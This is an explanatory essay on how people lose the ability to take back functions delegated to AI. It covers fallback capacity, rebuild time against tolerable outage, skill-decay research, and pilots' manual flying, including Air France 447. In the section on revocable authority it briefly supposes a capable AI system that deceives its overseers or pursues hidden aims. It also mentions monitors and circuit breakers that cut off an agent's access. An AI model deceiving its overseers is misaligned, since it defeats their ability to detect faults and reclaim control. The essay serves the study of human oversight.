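# Losing the human capacity to take back functions handed to AI

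## What is needed to take a function back

People and organisations delegate continuing functions to machines, contractors and now AI systems. For example, an autopilot flies an aircraft, an accounting program calculates depreciation, and a private company supervises offenders for the state. Whoever delegates a function usually keeps the right to take it back, through a contract, a statute or a settings menu, but may no longer be able to do the work. This risk tends to grow with time, because the people who knew how forget or retire and their successors never learn. Accounting firms, nuclear weapons plants, tax authorities and the US Navy have all had some version of this problem. It matters for AI governance because people often defend giving AI systems real authority by saying that humans can always withdraw it.

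One interviewee in *Effects of Large Language Model–Based Offerings on the Well-Being of Students* described parents who fought over which kind of car to buy. The father resisted automatics because he did not want to lose the skill of driving a manual. The mother drives only automatics and cannot drive a manual. If her licence covers both, as an ordinary American one does, she may take gear-changing back at any time by buying a manual car, but she would have to learn to drive it first.

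Recent proposals for AI agents deal carefully with the right to take a function back. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which covers software agents acting inside a person's accounts, calls for authorisation that is explicit, task-specific and revocable, so that the user can dismiss the agent and keep the account. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes automating the dismissal. If an agent's reputation score drops suddenly, or a monitor flags suspicious behaviour, "circuit breakers" cancel its access tokens all the way down the chain of sub-agents. That seems a sensible way to stop an agent, but it leaves open who then does the agent's work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that an organisation can keep its legal authority and its physical access to a system and still find intervention hard, because it has no workable alternative.

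### The five parts of fallback capacity

To take a function back from AI, people need practised skill, enough staff, usable records, tools and institutions, and knowledge of the current state of the work. These make up their fallback capacity, and any one of them can disappear while the others seem intact.

A city that has handed its payroll to AI may still have its clerks and an accurate binder of pay rules but have lost the skill, because nobody has worked out a back-payment by hand since the handover. How quickly a skill is lost and regained varies greatly with the task. The skill may also survive in too few people. Three excellent clerks who can each prepare 400 payslips a month will pay 1,200 people and leave 4,800 unpaid.

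Records decay less visibly. The binder contains the rules from eight years ago, and the supplier has since entered every new union agreement straight into the system. A competent clerk working from the binder will apply the wrong rates, even if the arithmetic is correct. Some rules were never in the binder because they were tacit knowledge, which its holders cannot fully write down and newcomers learn by working beside them.

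Even if the city still had the skill, staff and records, it could fail to take payroll back because it lacked the tools and institutions. For example, the bank may have closed the channel city staff used to submit payment files, the local college may have dropped its payroll course, and the committee where managers and unions settled disputed cases may have stopped meeting years ago.

The last part is the operational state, which consists of the system's past actions, commitments, assumptions and unfinished work. On the day the city switches the system off, 212 employees might be halfway through a correction, and a court might have lifted a deduction from somebody's wages that week. The other four parts erode over years, but the operational state can be lost in a second, even in an organisation that maintained everything else.

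Official planning guides cover some of these needs. The *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems*, from the US standards institute NIST, tells agencies to identify the resources they would need to resume work, such as facilities, personnel, equipment, software, data files, system components and vital records. It addresses skill through training and annual tests of the plan. For the state of the work, it uses a "recovery point", the moment to which backups can restore the data. Restored data is useful if a person can read it and see what to do next, which is less certain when the AI system stored the work in a form meant for its own use.

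### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), gives the standard account of why people lose the skill. She wrote about process plants, with examples from the flight deck. In her account, the designer, who may think the human operator unreliable and inefficient, automates as much as possible. That leaves the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Both jobs depend on abilities that people get and keep by doing the work the machine now does.

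The first requirement is manual skill. When an experienced operator moves a process to a new level, he makes few adjustments and the output moves smoothly to its target. A beginner overshoots, and his corrections make the output swing around the target. The difference is fine timing, which fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching an automatic controller may perform like a beginner again. If he takes over and sees the output swing, he will struggle to tell whether the fault is in the plant or in his own control. He is also taking over because something has gone wrong, which is when the plant needs better control than usual.

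Knowledge of how the plant behaves is also harder to recall when it is seldom used, and people learn it by trying actions and seeing what happens. Bainbridge thought that operators taught in a classroom without practical exercises would understand little of it and remember less. She also noted that operators of manual plants would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone responding to an alarm doesn't have that time, so they have to act on very little information about the plant's current state.

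Monitoring is no easier, because even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Keeping a log does not help much, because, as Bainbridge remarks, people can write down numbers without noticing them. If the company installed the computer because it decides better and faster than the operator, the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them.

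Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" reports some concern that the automated systems of her day, monitored by former manual operators, were "riding on their skills", and that nobody could expect later generations to have those skills. If so, the first supervisors make automation look safer than it is, because they can still take over when it fails, and their successes are treated as evidence that human backup works. A smooth takeover in the third year is weak evidence that one will be possible in the twenty-fifth. Reliable automation makes the problem worse by removing occasions for practice, and the paper's final irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training. At one plant Bainbridge knew of, managers had to be present through the night shift to stop operators switching the process to manual, even though manual operation would have helped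 them keep the skills needed to take over.

Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" presents an argument rather than new measurements. It cites experiments for several steps, but gives no data for its worry that later generations of operators will lack the skills of earlier ones. The operators it describes also take over for only minutes or hours, in a plant that still employs them. Reclaiming a function means taking it back permanently, and the operators may have left the company by then.

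### Skill loss that nobody sees

While the automation works, nobody has a reason to find out what the staff can still do. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) examines accountants whose firm had dropped a specialised program. It describes this kind of skill loss as "latent" because it stays hidden, possibly even from the people affected, until the system is gone. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) adds that workers and managers alike may fail to acknowledge latent deskilling. Asking staff whether they could cope without the automation is therefore a poor test of whether they could.

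Researchers disagree about how often business software has this effect. The 2018 paper reviews studies in which long use of computerised decision aids left auditors knowing less, but also a study of company-wide planning software that found no deskilling. Another study found that staff knew less about the task but more about the system, and that their knowledge of the system kept their performance up. This may do no harm while the system is running, but knowledge of the system is almost useless to staff who have to take the function back without it.

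*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, following the physicians Berzin and Topol, separates deskilling, where someone loses an ability they already have, from never-skilling, where a newcomer never develops the ability because AI does the thinking that would have built it. BMJ's *Don't let AI steal your first thought* (2026) compares never-skilling to learning to drive with the autopilot constantly on. When an organisation tries to rebuild a function, clerks whose skills have faded need only a refresher, but those who never learned need to be taught, and the people who could teach them have retired.

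Switching off an AI system does not restore the judgement and expertise people lost while relying on it, although managers may assume that it does. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) calls this lasting loss "capability debris". The idea is plausible, but the paper's two cases are weak evidence for it. The first is Amazon's abandoned hiring tool, and Frimpong concedes that there is no verified account of how it affected recruiters' judgement. The second is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, where the record concerns wrongly accused families, the fall of the cabinet and slow compensation rather than lost expertise. To support the claim that people lose capability, the paper relies on older automation research, including Bainbridge's, and on the 2018 study of the accountants.

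### Rebuild time and tolerable outage

Whether an organisation can take back a function depends mostly on its rebuild time and the tolerable outage. Rebuild time is how long it takes to restore enough fallback capacity to do the work at an acceptable standard. Tolerable outage is how long the work can go undone before the harm becomes unacceptable. Continuity planners already use this second measure, which the University of Oxford's *Business Continuity* glossary, quoting the international standard ISO 22301, calls the maximum tolerable period of disruption.

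Reclaiming is feasible without serious harm only if the rebuild time is shorter than the tolerable outage, or if the old system can keep running in the meantime. Write R for the rebuild time, T for the tolerable outage and K for the time the old system can safely run on after the decision to reclaim. If K is shorter than R, the work goes undone for R − K, so the condition is

R − K < T.

Ordinary continuity planning deals with a different and easier problem, which is keeping essential work going until normal operations return. Tolerable outages are naturally measured in hours. In the illustrative sample analysis in NIST's guide, an agency can do without invoice processing for 72 hours and without budget preparation for 36. US federal agencies must have their essential functions running again within 12 hours of a disruption and be able to sustain them from another site for up to 30 days. Staff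 can get through a month by working overtime and putting off the hard cases until the usual system is back. Taking a function back from AI has no such end date, so an organisation could pass every continuity exercise it runs and still be unable to do it.

In the city example, with invented numbers, the AI system stops the day before payday. Employees can wait about 10 days for their money before many of them miss rent, so T is 10 days. The city can extend T by asking the bank to repeat last month's payments. This is degraded operation, which means performing the function in a simpler, less accurate way. New recruits get nothing, and people who have left get paid. If the city can tolerate this for two paydays, the third falls on day 60, and adding the 10 days employees can wait makes T 70 days.

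The city has three of the fifteen clerks it needs, and recruiting the other twelve takes 90 days. Meanwhile, it can reconstruct the current pay rules from eight years of union agreements, which takes 120 days. Training requires both the recruits and the rules, and takes another 60 days. R is therefore 120 + 60 = 180 days, and the city misses its deadline by 110. With an up-to-date rulebook, recruitment would be the bottleneck, so R would fall only to 90 + 60 = 150 days and the city would still miss by 80. If it had also kept in touch with a dozen former clerks who could return within 14 days and needed 30 days of refresher practice, R would be 44 days and the city could reclaim its payroll. It would still need some slack to correct two months of wrong payments. According to NIST's guide, the target for restoring a system must normally be shorter than the maximum downtime, because staff then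 have to reprocess the work.

Otherwise the outcome depends on K, which depends on why the city wants its payroll back. In a dispute over price, the supplier can probably run the system for another six months, which gives the city enough time. If the supplier has gone bankrupt or an intruder controls the system, K may be zero. Over time, R grows as clerks leave, and T shrinks as the pension and tax offices come to rely on the payroll system's output.

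### What a revocable grant of authority is worth

A government that gives a very capable AI system authority over benefit claims or the dispatch of electricity can make the grant revocable and count that as a safeguard. In effect it holds an option, a right to act later once it knows more, which is valuable only if the government can use it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the grant has an 80% chance of going well, for a gain of 10, and a 20% chance of going badly. If it goes badly, the loss is 5 if the government can take the function back and 60 if it cannot. The grant is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7 if the government can reverse it and 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4 if it cannot, in which case the government should refuse it. The law might read the same in both cases. If the government's chance of managing the reversal is p, the grant is worth 11p − 4, which is positive only when p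 is above roughly 36%. Different numbers would change this threshold, but the value of the grant would still depend on how likely the government is to manage the reversal.

Officials will probably overestimate p because they sign when it is highest, while the people who used to do the work are still on staff. It falls afterwards, but latent deskilling hides the decline.

Very capable AI also makes K harder to count on. The strongest reason to withdraw authority from such a system would be discovering that it deceives its overseers or pursues aims they do not share. Few people would then want to keep it running for another six months while they train people to replace it. Without K, the rebuild has to be finished within the tolerable outage. The function need not return to people at all if a different AI system can take it over in days. This works well when a supplier goes bankrupt, but less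 well when a fault found in one system is likely to be present in its competitors.

People don't need to be able to do everything they delegate. Keeping a fallback costs money, and for many functions the loss hardly matters. The mother who cannot drive a manual, for example, can buy another automatic. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) proposes aiming for "governable dependence", which people can observe, which suits the role, and which preserves the human capacities the role still requires. The hard cases arise when an institution still names a person as the supervisor or backup, because that person may formally keep the role for years after losing the ability to perform it.

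## How fast unused skills fade and what relearning costs

How long an organisation needs to rebuild a function depends partly on what its former practitioners remember and how fast they can relearn the rest. Psychologists have studied both questions since the early 1900s. To measure skill decay, they train people on a task to a set standard, test them, keep them away from the task for days or months, and test them again to see how far their performance has dropped.

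Studies score performance in different units, such as errors or seconds, so reviewers who want to combine them convert each result into an effect size, written d. This is the change in the average score divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that newly trained payroll clerks get 80 payslips out of 100 right on average, with a standard deviation of 10. A year later, without practice, they average 70. Then

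d = (70 − 80) / 10 = −1.

If the scores follow a bell curve, the average clerk is now worse than about 84% of the clerks were at the end of training. If the clerks' scores had varied less, with a standard deviation of 5, the same loss of ten payslips would give d = −2. A manager therefore can't tell from a large d how many payslips will be wrong.

### How much people lose

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) is the best-known attempt to pool this research. It used 189 data points from 53 articles and reported that the loss grew from d = −0.01 right after training to d = −1.4 after more than a year without practice. On a bell curve, d = −1.4 means that about 92% of people did better at the end of training than the average person did after the gap. The paper appears to misread this percentage, because it describes the average person as performing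 at less than 92% of the earlier level, which sounds like a modest loss.

The evidence for gaps of more than a year was also thin. The detailed results give an average of −1.27, rather than −1.4, from only three data points. People also seemed to lose more after a week than after two months, probably because researchers had used different tasks for the short and long gaps.

In a doctoral dissertation, *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, Tatel (2023) reran the 1998 review's analysis on studies from the same period but kept only skills with a motor component, such as typing or tracking a moving target. This excluded some of the review's tasks, such as memorising nonsense syllables. The table shows d for each length of gap, with the number of data points in brackets. Tatel's figures are for accuracy, and the first includes tests on the day of training.

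| Gap without practice | Arthur and colleagues, all skills | Tatel, motor skills |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 days | −1.01 (89) | −0.13 (91) |
| 8 to 14 days | −1.52 (13) | −0.75 (9) |
| 15 to 28 days | −0.93 (19) | −0.66 (14) |
| 29 to 90 days | −0.65 (33) | −0.71 (67) |
| 91 to 180 days | −1.39 (7) | −0.18 (2) |
| 181 to 365 days | −1.03 (11) | −1.12 (6) |
| More than 365 days | −1.27 (3) | −2.51 (7) |

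Most of the apparent first-week collapse disappears, and the loss after a year roughly doubles. Seven data points are still too few to establish the size of that loss.

The dissertation's main analysis uses studies from all years. Tatel and Phillip Ackerman, the dissertation's adviser, published it as *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), which covers 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports. They treated time without practice as a continuous variable rather than sorting it into bins, and estimated a monthly loss of 0.08 standard deviations for accuracy and 0.06 for speed and for scores that mix the two. At these rates, people lost half of what they had gained in training after about 6.5 months without use for accuracy, 13 months for speed and 11 months for mixed scores.

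Tatel's dissertation illustrates this with nearly the same data. Training raised accuracy by 1.49 standard deviations on average. The fitted line starts with a loss of 0.25 standard deviations and adds 0.08 a month, so the loss after six months is 0.73, about half the gain. By extrapolating, Tatel estimates that the whole gain would be gone after about 15 months for accuracy, 27 for speed and 30 for mixed scores.

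Those last estimates are less reliable than the half-way points. The longest gap used to fit the lines was 24 months, so two of the three estimates lie outside the data. Only 14 of the 493 gaps were longer than a year, and Tatel left out two, of five and ten years, because results so far from the rest would have skewed the estimate. A straight line must also fail at some point, since it eventually predicts that people will perform worse than before training.

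Results also varied widely around the averages. The length of the gap explained about 14% of the variation between studies in accuracy and 5% in speed. A manager who knows only that staff last did a job a year ago can therefore predict very little about how well they would do it now.

### Which skills last longer

Arthur and colleagues found that cognitive tasks faded more than physical ones (d = −1.15 against −0.75) and that accuracy faded much more than speed (−1.00 against −0.32). Both findings suggest a problem for payroll, which is cognitive work that has to be accurate, but they overlap because 95 of the 109 data points for cognitive tasks measured accuracy. The comparisons also combine periods without practice of all lengths, and 88% of the data points came from laboratory studies.

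Job skills may last longer than skills learned in a laboratory. In Tatel's analysis, accuracy declined more slowly on real-world tasks than on laboratory ones, and skill at complex tasks tended to last longer than skill at simple ones. The real-world tasks were also more complex, so it is unclear whether realism or complexity slowed the decline. The decline may have been slower because people put more effort into learning a difficult task, or care more about a real one.

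None of this settles how fast skills fade in knowledge work. The newer review covers only skills that end in a physical action, so it would count preparing a dish but not reciting the recipe. A clerk working out a back-payment does little physically beyond typing, and she might forget which rule applies. The nearest substitute is a review by Wang and colleagues (2013), which Tatel describes. It covered only skills relevant to organisations and found a loss of 0.71 standard deviations at three to six months, but it had no data on longer gaps.

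The largest difference in the 1998 review was between retests under the same conditions as the training, where the average loss was 0.94, and retests under changed conditions, where it was 2.07. Only four data points had changed conditions, so the size of this effect is very uncertain. It still matters for taking back work from AI, because a clerk who returns to payroll after eight years will find new software, forms and union agreements.

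### Savings in relearning

People who go back to a skill often do badly at first and then improve quickly. Psychologists call the time they save, compared with learning from scratch, the savings:

savings = 1 − (time to relearn / time to learn originally).

The evidence on very long gaps in practice comes mostly from a few early psychologists who experimented on themselves or their colleagues. As Tatel recounts, Swift learned to type over 50 days, stopped for two years and 35 days, and then retrained for 11 days to compare the two learning curves. Hill, who had learned to type in five months of daily practice, tested how fast the skill came back after 25 years and again after 50, by then over 80. The subjects typically could not match their old performance when they started again, but they relearned the skill in less time than it first took.

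If trainees lose all their gains within 15 to 30 months, they may score like beginners on the first test but still get back to standard much sooner than beginners would. For an organisation that wants to take a function back, the time needed to relearn it is often more useful to know than the first test score.

In the payroll example, former clerks needed 30 days of training and new recruits needed 60, so the savings were 50%. If the savings were only 20%, the city would need 14 days to bring the clerks back and 48 to retrain them, leaving eight days of the 70-day tolerable outage to correct the wrong payments. With no savings, bringing the clerks back and retraining them would take 74 days, and the city would miss its deadline by four days.

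Payroll staff can make and correct mistakes during their first weeks back, but for a nurse starting CPR or an airline pilot taking over from an autopilot, the first attempt is what counts. Many studies measure first attempts poorly. Tatel gives the example of a golfer who misses the first putt of a retest by more than two feet and leaves the other nine within six inches of the hole. The average of the ten putts looks like good retention, although much of it reflects relearning during the test.

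This may help explain why 378 of the 1,352 results in the dissertation showed people doing better after the gap than before it. Most of those gaps were a week or less, but 122 were longer, and people do not normally get better at a task by leaving it alone for a month. Besides relearning during the test, Tatel suggests that some people had practised during the gap without the researchers reporting it, and that others had changed the balance between speed and accuracy. A person who comes back nervous may work slowly and make few errors, and an accuracy score will not show the lost speed. All three problems can make decay look smaller than it is, so the published averages may overstate how well people do on their first attempt.

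*Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* (2024) shows the difficulty of measuring skill loss in an experiment on 150 people, who returned after a month to two air traffic control tasks or two versions of a search task. Different ways of measuring and analysing performance led to biased conclusions about how much skill people had lost, especially when they were relearning during the test. An organisation that tests its fallback staff should therefore record their first attempt separately from the time they take to get back to standard.

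### What slows the loss

Overlearning, which means continuing to practise after the first success, can slow decay. A 1992 meta-analysis by Driskell and colleagues found a moderate benefit (d = 0.63). Arthur and colleagues found little effect, but 83% of their data points had no information about extra practice, and the rest covered a narrow range. They also doubted that the term meant much, since researchers often count one error-free trial as mastery. People keep learning after that, so overlearning may simply be more learning. Either way, a clerk's training should continue past the first correct payslip.

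Occasional use seems to help too. In Tatel's data, accuracy declined by about 0.06 standard deviations a month less when people had some chance to practise during the gap or took an extra test partway through. That is a large difference, since the average decline was 0.08 a month. But it comes from comparing different studies, so other differences between them may explain part of it, and speed showed no such effect. If the effect on accuracy is real, regularly testing fallback staff would also help them stay accurate. An annual test may come too late for new trainees, who lose half their gain in accuracy in little more than six months.

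Simple refresher exercises may not be enough to restore lost skills. Tatel's dissertation cites work by Henik and colleagues (1999) in which they often failed to do so for military tasks such as operating a tank's gunner position. Proper retraining costs more. One estimate cited in the dissertation puts basic training in the US military at $36,000 per recruit, before any specialist courses. If the cost of retraining is proportional to its length, and we assume relearning takes half as long as the original training, bringing a lapsed recruit back to standard would cost about $18,000, and the military would have to pay again after every long gap.

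Medicine has the same problem even without automation, because doctors take research posts, deploy with the military, or go years without seeing certain cases. Surgical residents returning from research posts felt less proficient at complex technical skills, and their supervisors agreed. Military physicians back from deployment lacked confidence in acute and routine procedures, especially those they had rarely performed while away. Formal certification does little to prevent this. In one study that Tatel cites, only 5% of medical students could pass a first aid and basic life support assessment two years after first qualifying in those skills.

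### When the teachers have gone

Much of this research follows people who have only just learned a task, and a clerk with twenty years' experience may remember more. Arthur and colleagues cite a 1979 study by Bahrick in which people with earlier training remembered more over the long term than first-time learners, even though both groups had reached the same level by the end of the course. The averages may therefore overstate how much experienced workers forget. They also don't cover people hired after the handover, who never learned the skill and would have to learn it from scratch.

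The research also deals mainly with individuals, and Arthur and colleagues listed the decay of team skills as a subject that still needs study. Fifteen clerks who each remember their own part of payroll may have forgotten who checks whose work. Researchers can test only the people who come back. In one study in Tatel's data, 13,176 people took the test at the end of training, 726 took the first retest and 258 took the second. If an employer called up its former staff, many of them probably wouldn't come back either, and those who did might not be typical.

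The most serious omission from these studies is the case where nobody is left to teach. Swift could go back to typing because he still had a typewriter and could see his mistakes on the page. Soldiers on a refresher course have instructors, and medical students have examiners who know the correct procedure. An organisation that delegated a function decades ago may have nobody who can tell good work from bad.

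Suppose an experienced payroll clerk can train only two recruits at a time, the course takes 60 days, and newly trained clerks are not yet fit to teach. Three experienced clerks can train twelve recruits in two rounds, or 120 days. One experienced clerk needs six rounds, or 360 days. If there are none, the city cannot use the rate of decay or the savings to predict how long training will take, because somebody must first work out how to do the job from the records and by trial and error.

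## Airline pilots who must take over from the autopilot

Airline pilots take over from the autopilot on almost every flight, usually to land. Occasionally they have to take over without warning at cruising altitude because something has failed.

Several systems share the work of flying a modern airliner. The autopilot moves the flight controls and the autothrottle sets the engine thrust. The flight director calculates which control inputs the route requires and displays them as crossbars, which a pilot flying by hand can follow. The flight management computer holds the route the crew entered before departure, tracks the aircraft's position and starts each new leg at the right point. An alerting system monitors the instruments and reports faults.

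The pilots' work depends on which automated systems they lose. Without the autopilot, they have to move the controls but can still follow the flight director's crossbars. If they also lose the flight director, they must read speed, altitude and attitude from the instruments and choose each input themselves. Without the flight management computer, they also have to work out where the aircraft is and what comes next. If the alerting system misses a faulty instrument, they can find it only by comparing it with the others. Flying by hand therefore takes a good deal of thinking as well as hand-eye skill.

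### Sixteen pilots in a simulator

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) starts from a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots in instrument flying and retested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but had become much worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of completed steps and picturing the aircraft's position.

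Today's airline pilots fly constantly, but they mostly supervise the autopilot. Airlines expect them to check the computer's work, for example by estimating for themselves where to begin the descent. Casner and colleagues wanted to know whether this checking was enough to preserve pilots' skills.

The study's 16 pilots, seven captains and nine first officers, flew the Boeing 747-400 for US airlines and had an average of 17,844 flying hours. Each pilot flew into Memphis in a NASA simulator, and the airport was new to most of them. A second pilot, working with the researchers, did routine tasks on request but gave no advice.

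The pilots flew the arrival with the autopilot, then by hand with the flight director, then by hand from the instruments alone. They flew the approach and the missed approach, in which the crew breaks off the landing and climbs away, only by hand. The researchers counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed, more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or far enough off course that the indicator reached the end of its scale.

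| Phase and assignment | Errors with autopilot | Errors by hand with flight director | Errors by hand from instruments alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival: course | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Arrival: speed | 4 of 48 | 11 of 48 | 7 of 48 |
| Arrival: altitude | 1 of 48 | 5 of 48 | 5 of 48 |
| Approach: line to the runway | not flown | 0 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Approach: descent path | not flown | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
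| Approach: speed | not flown | 0 of 48 | 3 of 48 |
| Approach: altitude | not flown | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Missed approach: course | not flown | 1 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| Missed approach: speed | not flown | 2 of 32 | 12 of 32 |
| Missed approach: altitude | not flown | 0 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

The researchers concluded that hand-flying and instrument scanning were largely intact, even though only two of the 16 pilots ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. The differences on the arrival and the approach were not statistically significant. But with so few pilots, the study could easily have missed a real difference, and some errors were large. The seven speed errors pilots made on the arrival while flying from the instruments alone averaged 42 knots.

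The highest error rate, 12 of 32 speed assignments in the missed approach, is hard to interpret because the paper's table and text conflict. The table lists it under flying from the instruments alone, as above, but in the text the researchers attribute the higher rate to flying with the flight director. Werfelman (2015), in *Use It or Lose It*, an article for the Flight Safety Foundation, repeats both versions without resolving the conflict.

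Pilots had more trouble when the researchers took away the flight management computer and asked them to navigate by radio beacons, which have to be tuned one after another. All had trained on this equipment, but none still practised with it. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly, so they had not forgotten how to work it, but many lost track of the flight. Four read a lower altitude off the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it. Seven misjudged where to break off the approach, three went below the minimum altitude, six flew the wrong heading as they climbed away, and only one pilot made none of these errors.

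The researchers also introduced three instrument faults after secretly disabling the alerts. Pilots almost always noticed something was wrong but were worse at identifying the fault. When one altimeter lagged, only 11 compared it with the others, and 12 followed it until they were more than 300 feet off their altitude. Nine correctly diagnosed a faulty heading indicator.

In the most dangerous test, the researchers blocked the sensors that fed every airspeed display. Fifteen pilots diagnosed the problem, but 15 also followed the false speed until they triggered the stall warning, which shakes the control column. Half the pilots triggered it between four and 13 times. Pilots who had practised with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training did no better on any of the faults, perhaps because airlines rehearse only a few familiar ones.

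### Whether watching is practice

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about their current task, the flight more generally or something unrelated. Their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time when the autopilot was flying. When they flew by hand, the figure was 12% with the flight director and 7% with the instruments alone.

Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) and triggered more stall warnings during the airspeed failure (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who follow the flight while the computer navigates keep practising the necessary thinking, and that this skill fades in pilots who don't. If so, attentive supervision can preserve some of the skills that Bainbridge expected operators to lose.

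The evidence for this is weak. With only 16 pilots, a correlation of 0.56 is compatible with a true value between about 0.1 and 0.8. The researchers also measured attention and performance on the same day, so the pilots who did badly may have been distracted that day, whatever their habits over the previous ten years.

The study had no comparison group of pilots who regularly flew without automation and no earlier scores for the same pilots, so it can identify weak skills but not how far they had declined. All the pilots were volunteers who had learned to fly by hand before they came to rely on automation. Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring result on hand-flying may not hold if future pilots get less of that training. John Hansman of MIT told Inside Science (*How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots’ Performance*, 2014) that 16 pilots was a reasonable number because realistic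 simulator studies are so expensive.

### Air France 447

The airspeed failure in the simulator resembles the one that began the events leading to the crash of Air France flight 447. The plane, an Airbus A330, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. France's air accident investigator, the BEA, published its final report in 2012, after searchers recovered the flight recorders from the Atlantic.

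The captain left the cockpit to rest at about 2:02 UTC, leaving two copilots in charge. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control, probably because ice crystals had blocked the airspeed probes. The copilot who was flying took the controls and pulled the nose up sharply. Eleven seconds later his colleague said they had lost the speed readings. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed, while the second copilot told the first several times to descend.

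At 2:10:51 the stall warning began to sound continuously. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The copilot applied full thrust and kept pulling the nose up. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and then fell. When the captain returned at 2:11:42, the aircraft was descending at about 10,000 feet a minute. None of the three men identified the stall, and the aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

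The BEA found that the aircraft was handled badly, and described the copilot's inputs as abrupt and excessive. But neither copilot had ever trained in flight to handle the aircraft manually at high altitude or to deal with unreliable airspeed there. They had practised stalls at low altitude, in exercises where they knew the warning was coming. Their everyday flying had not taught them either, because airliners cruise on autopilot. For this particular skill, the problem was therefore that the copilots had never learned it (never-skilling), not that automation had eroded it. The report also cites an internal Air France review, which found that some long-haul pilots and some recently trained ones flew poorly. This is some evidence of a wider weakness, but it does not establish that those pilots had once flown better.

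Surprise also mattered. The BEA considered it a normal reaction for any crew when the autopilot suddenly disconnects in cruise. In the earlier airspeed failures it studied, crews never applied the emergency manoeuvre, and almost all of those who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant, but their aircraft stayed close to their flight paths. The crew of flight 447 made the same diagnostic mistakes, but the copilot also kept the nose up, and the BEA could not determine why. He may have been absorbed in keeping the wings level, or may have wanted to climb out of the cloud.

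The cockpit displays made the situation harder to understand. The computers had detected that the airspeeds disagreed but did not display this to the crew. One message gave a maximum speed and no minimum, which could suggest that the danger was flying too fast. The flight director's crossbars disappeared and came back, at one point indicating a climb. Worst of all, the stall warning cut out whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, and it started again when the copilot correctly lowered the nose. Even a pilot in perfect practice would have struggled with that, and at least twice the copilot responded by pulling back up.

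In the simulator, 14 of Casner's 16 pilots lowered the nose at the first stall warning. They knew that researchers were testing them, and they didn't have to read a flood of fault messages. The comparison with flight 447 is loose because the aircraft and the failures differed, but it fits the view that surprise and confusing displays were major causes of that crash.

### Rules, checks and hand-flying

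The copilot in the left seat had flown the outward leg to Rio partly to meet the rules on recent experience, which limit how long pilots can go without flying before they must requalify. According to Casner and colleagues, US rules let a pilot who has not flown for almost two years fly without passengers in conditions good enough to navigate by sight, but the limit for flying on instruments is six months. Such rules ensure some recent flying, but they did not ensure that the Air France copilots had practised what they needed that night.

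Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, describes annual proficiency checks for pilots in both the United States and Europe, but no requirement to practise hand-flying more often than that. Examiners usually assess hand-flying briefly, as part of a larger scenario, so a pilot can pass the check after a year with little manual practice.

Training has changed since the accident. The BEA asked the European regulator, EASA, to require regular exercises in recovering from a stall by hand, including at high altitude. US airlines must now train pilots to fly by hand without reliable airspeed readings and to prevent and recover from stalls, according to *Flightpath Management* (2022), guidance from the US regulator, the FAA. The FAA also warns that pilots know many of the hand-flown exercises so well that these may not measure their real skill, and it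 advises airlines to add unexpected ones.

Most of the FAA's advice on everyday flying is not binding. The agency advises airlines to let pilots fly whole departures and arrivals by hand when conditions allow, and sometimes entire flights, with different combinations of the autopilot, autothrottle and flight director switched off. Switching off the flight director should help, because Casner and colleagues thought that following its crossbars by hand was probably not enough to keep instrument scanning sharp. But none of the suggested combinations includes switching off the flight management computer, which handled the mental tasks that the pilots in the simulator found hardest to take back.

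Regulators also lack good evidence on how much practice is enough. The FAA advises against quotas, such as ten hours of hand-flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. Leonidov tries to calculate an interval by assuming that skill declines exponentially:

skill after t months = starting skill × e^(−λt).

If a pilot loses 30% in four months, the decay rate λ is about 0.09 per month, and the pilot falls below Leonidov's minimum standard of 80% after two and a half months. Leonidov attributes the 30% to Casner and colleagues, but they measured no such decline. Their paper gives four months as the gap in the 1971 experiment, and reports that mind-wandering was associated with roughly 30% of the variation in navigation errors. The calculation therefore gives no real support for practising about every ten weeks.

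Leonidov also counts 73 cases between 2010 and 2024 in which airline crews lost control in flight, and links 41 of them (56%) to poor manual skill, late recognition of the aircraft's state or wrong control inputs. Flight 447 involved several of these problems but happened a year before the period covered. The count does not separate pilots who had lost a skill from those who had never learned it or were misled by their instruments, so it does not show how many accidents more hand-flying would prevent.

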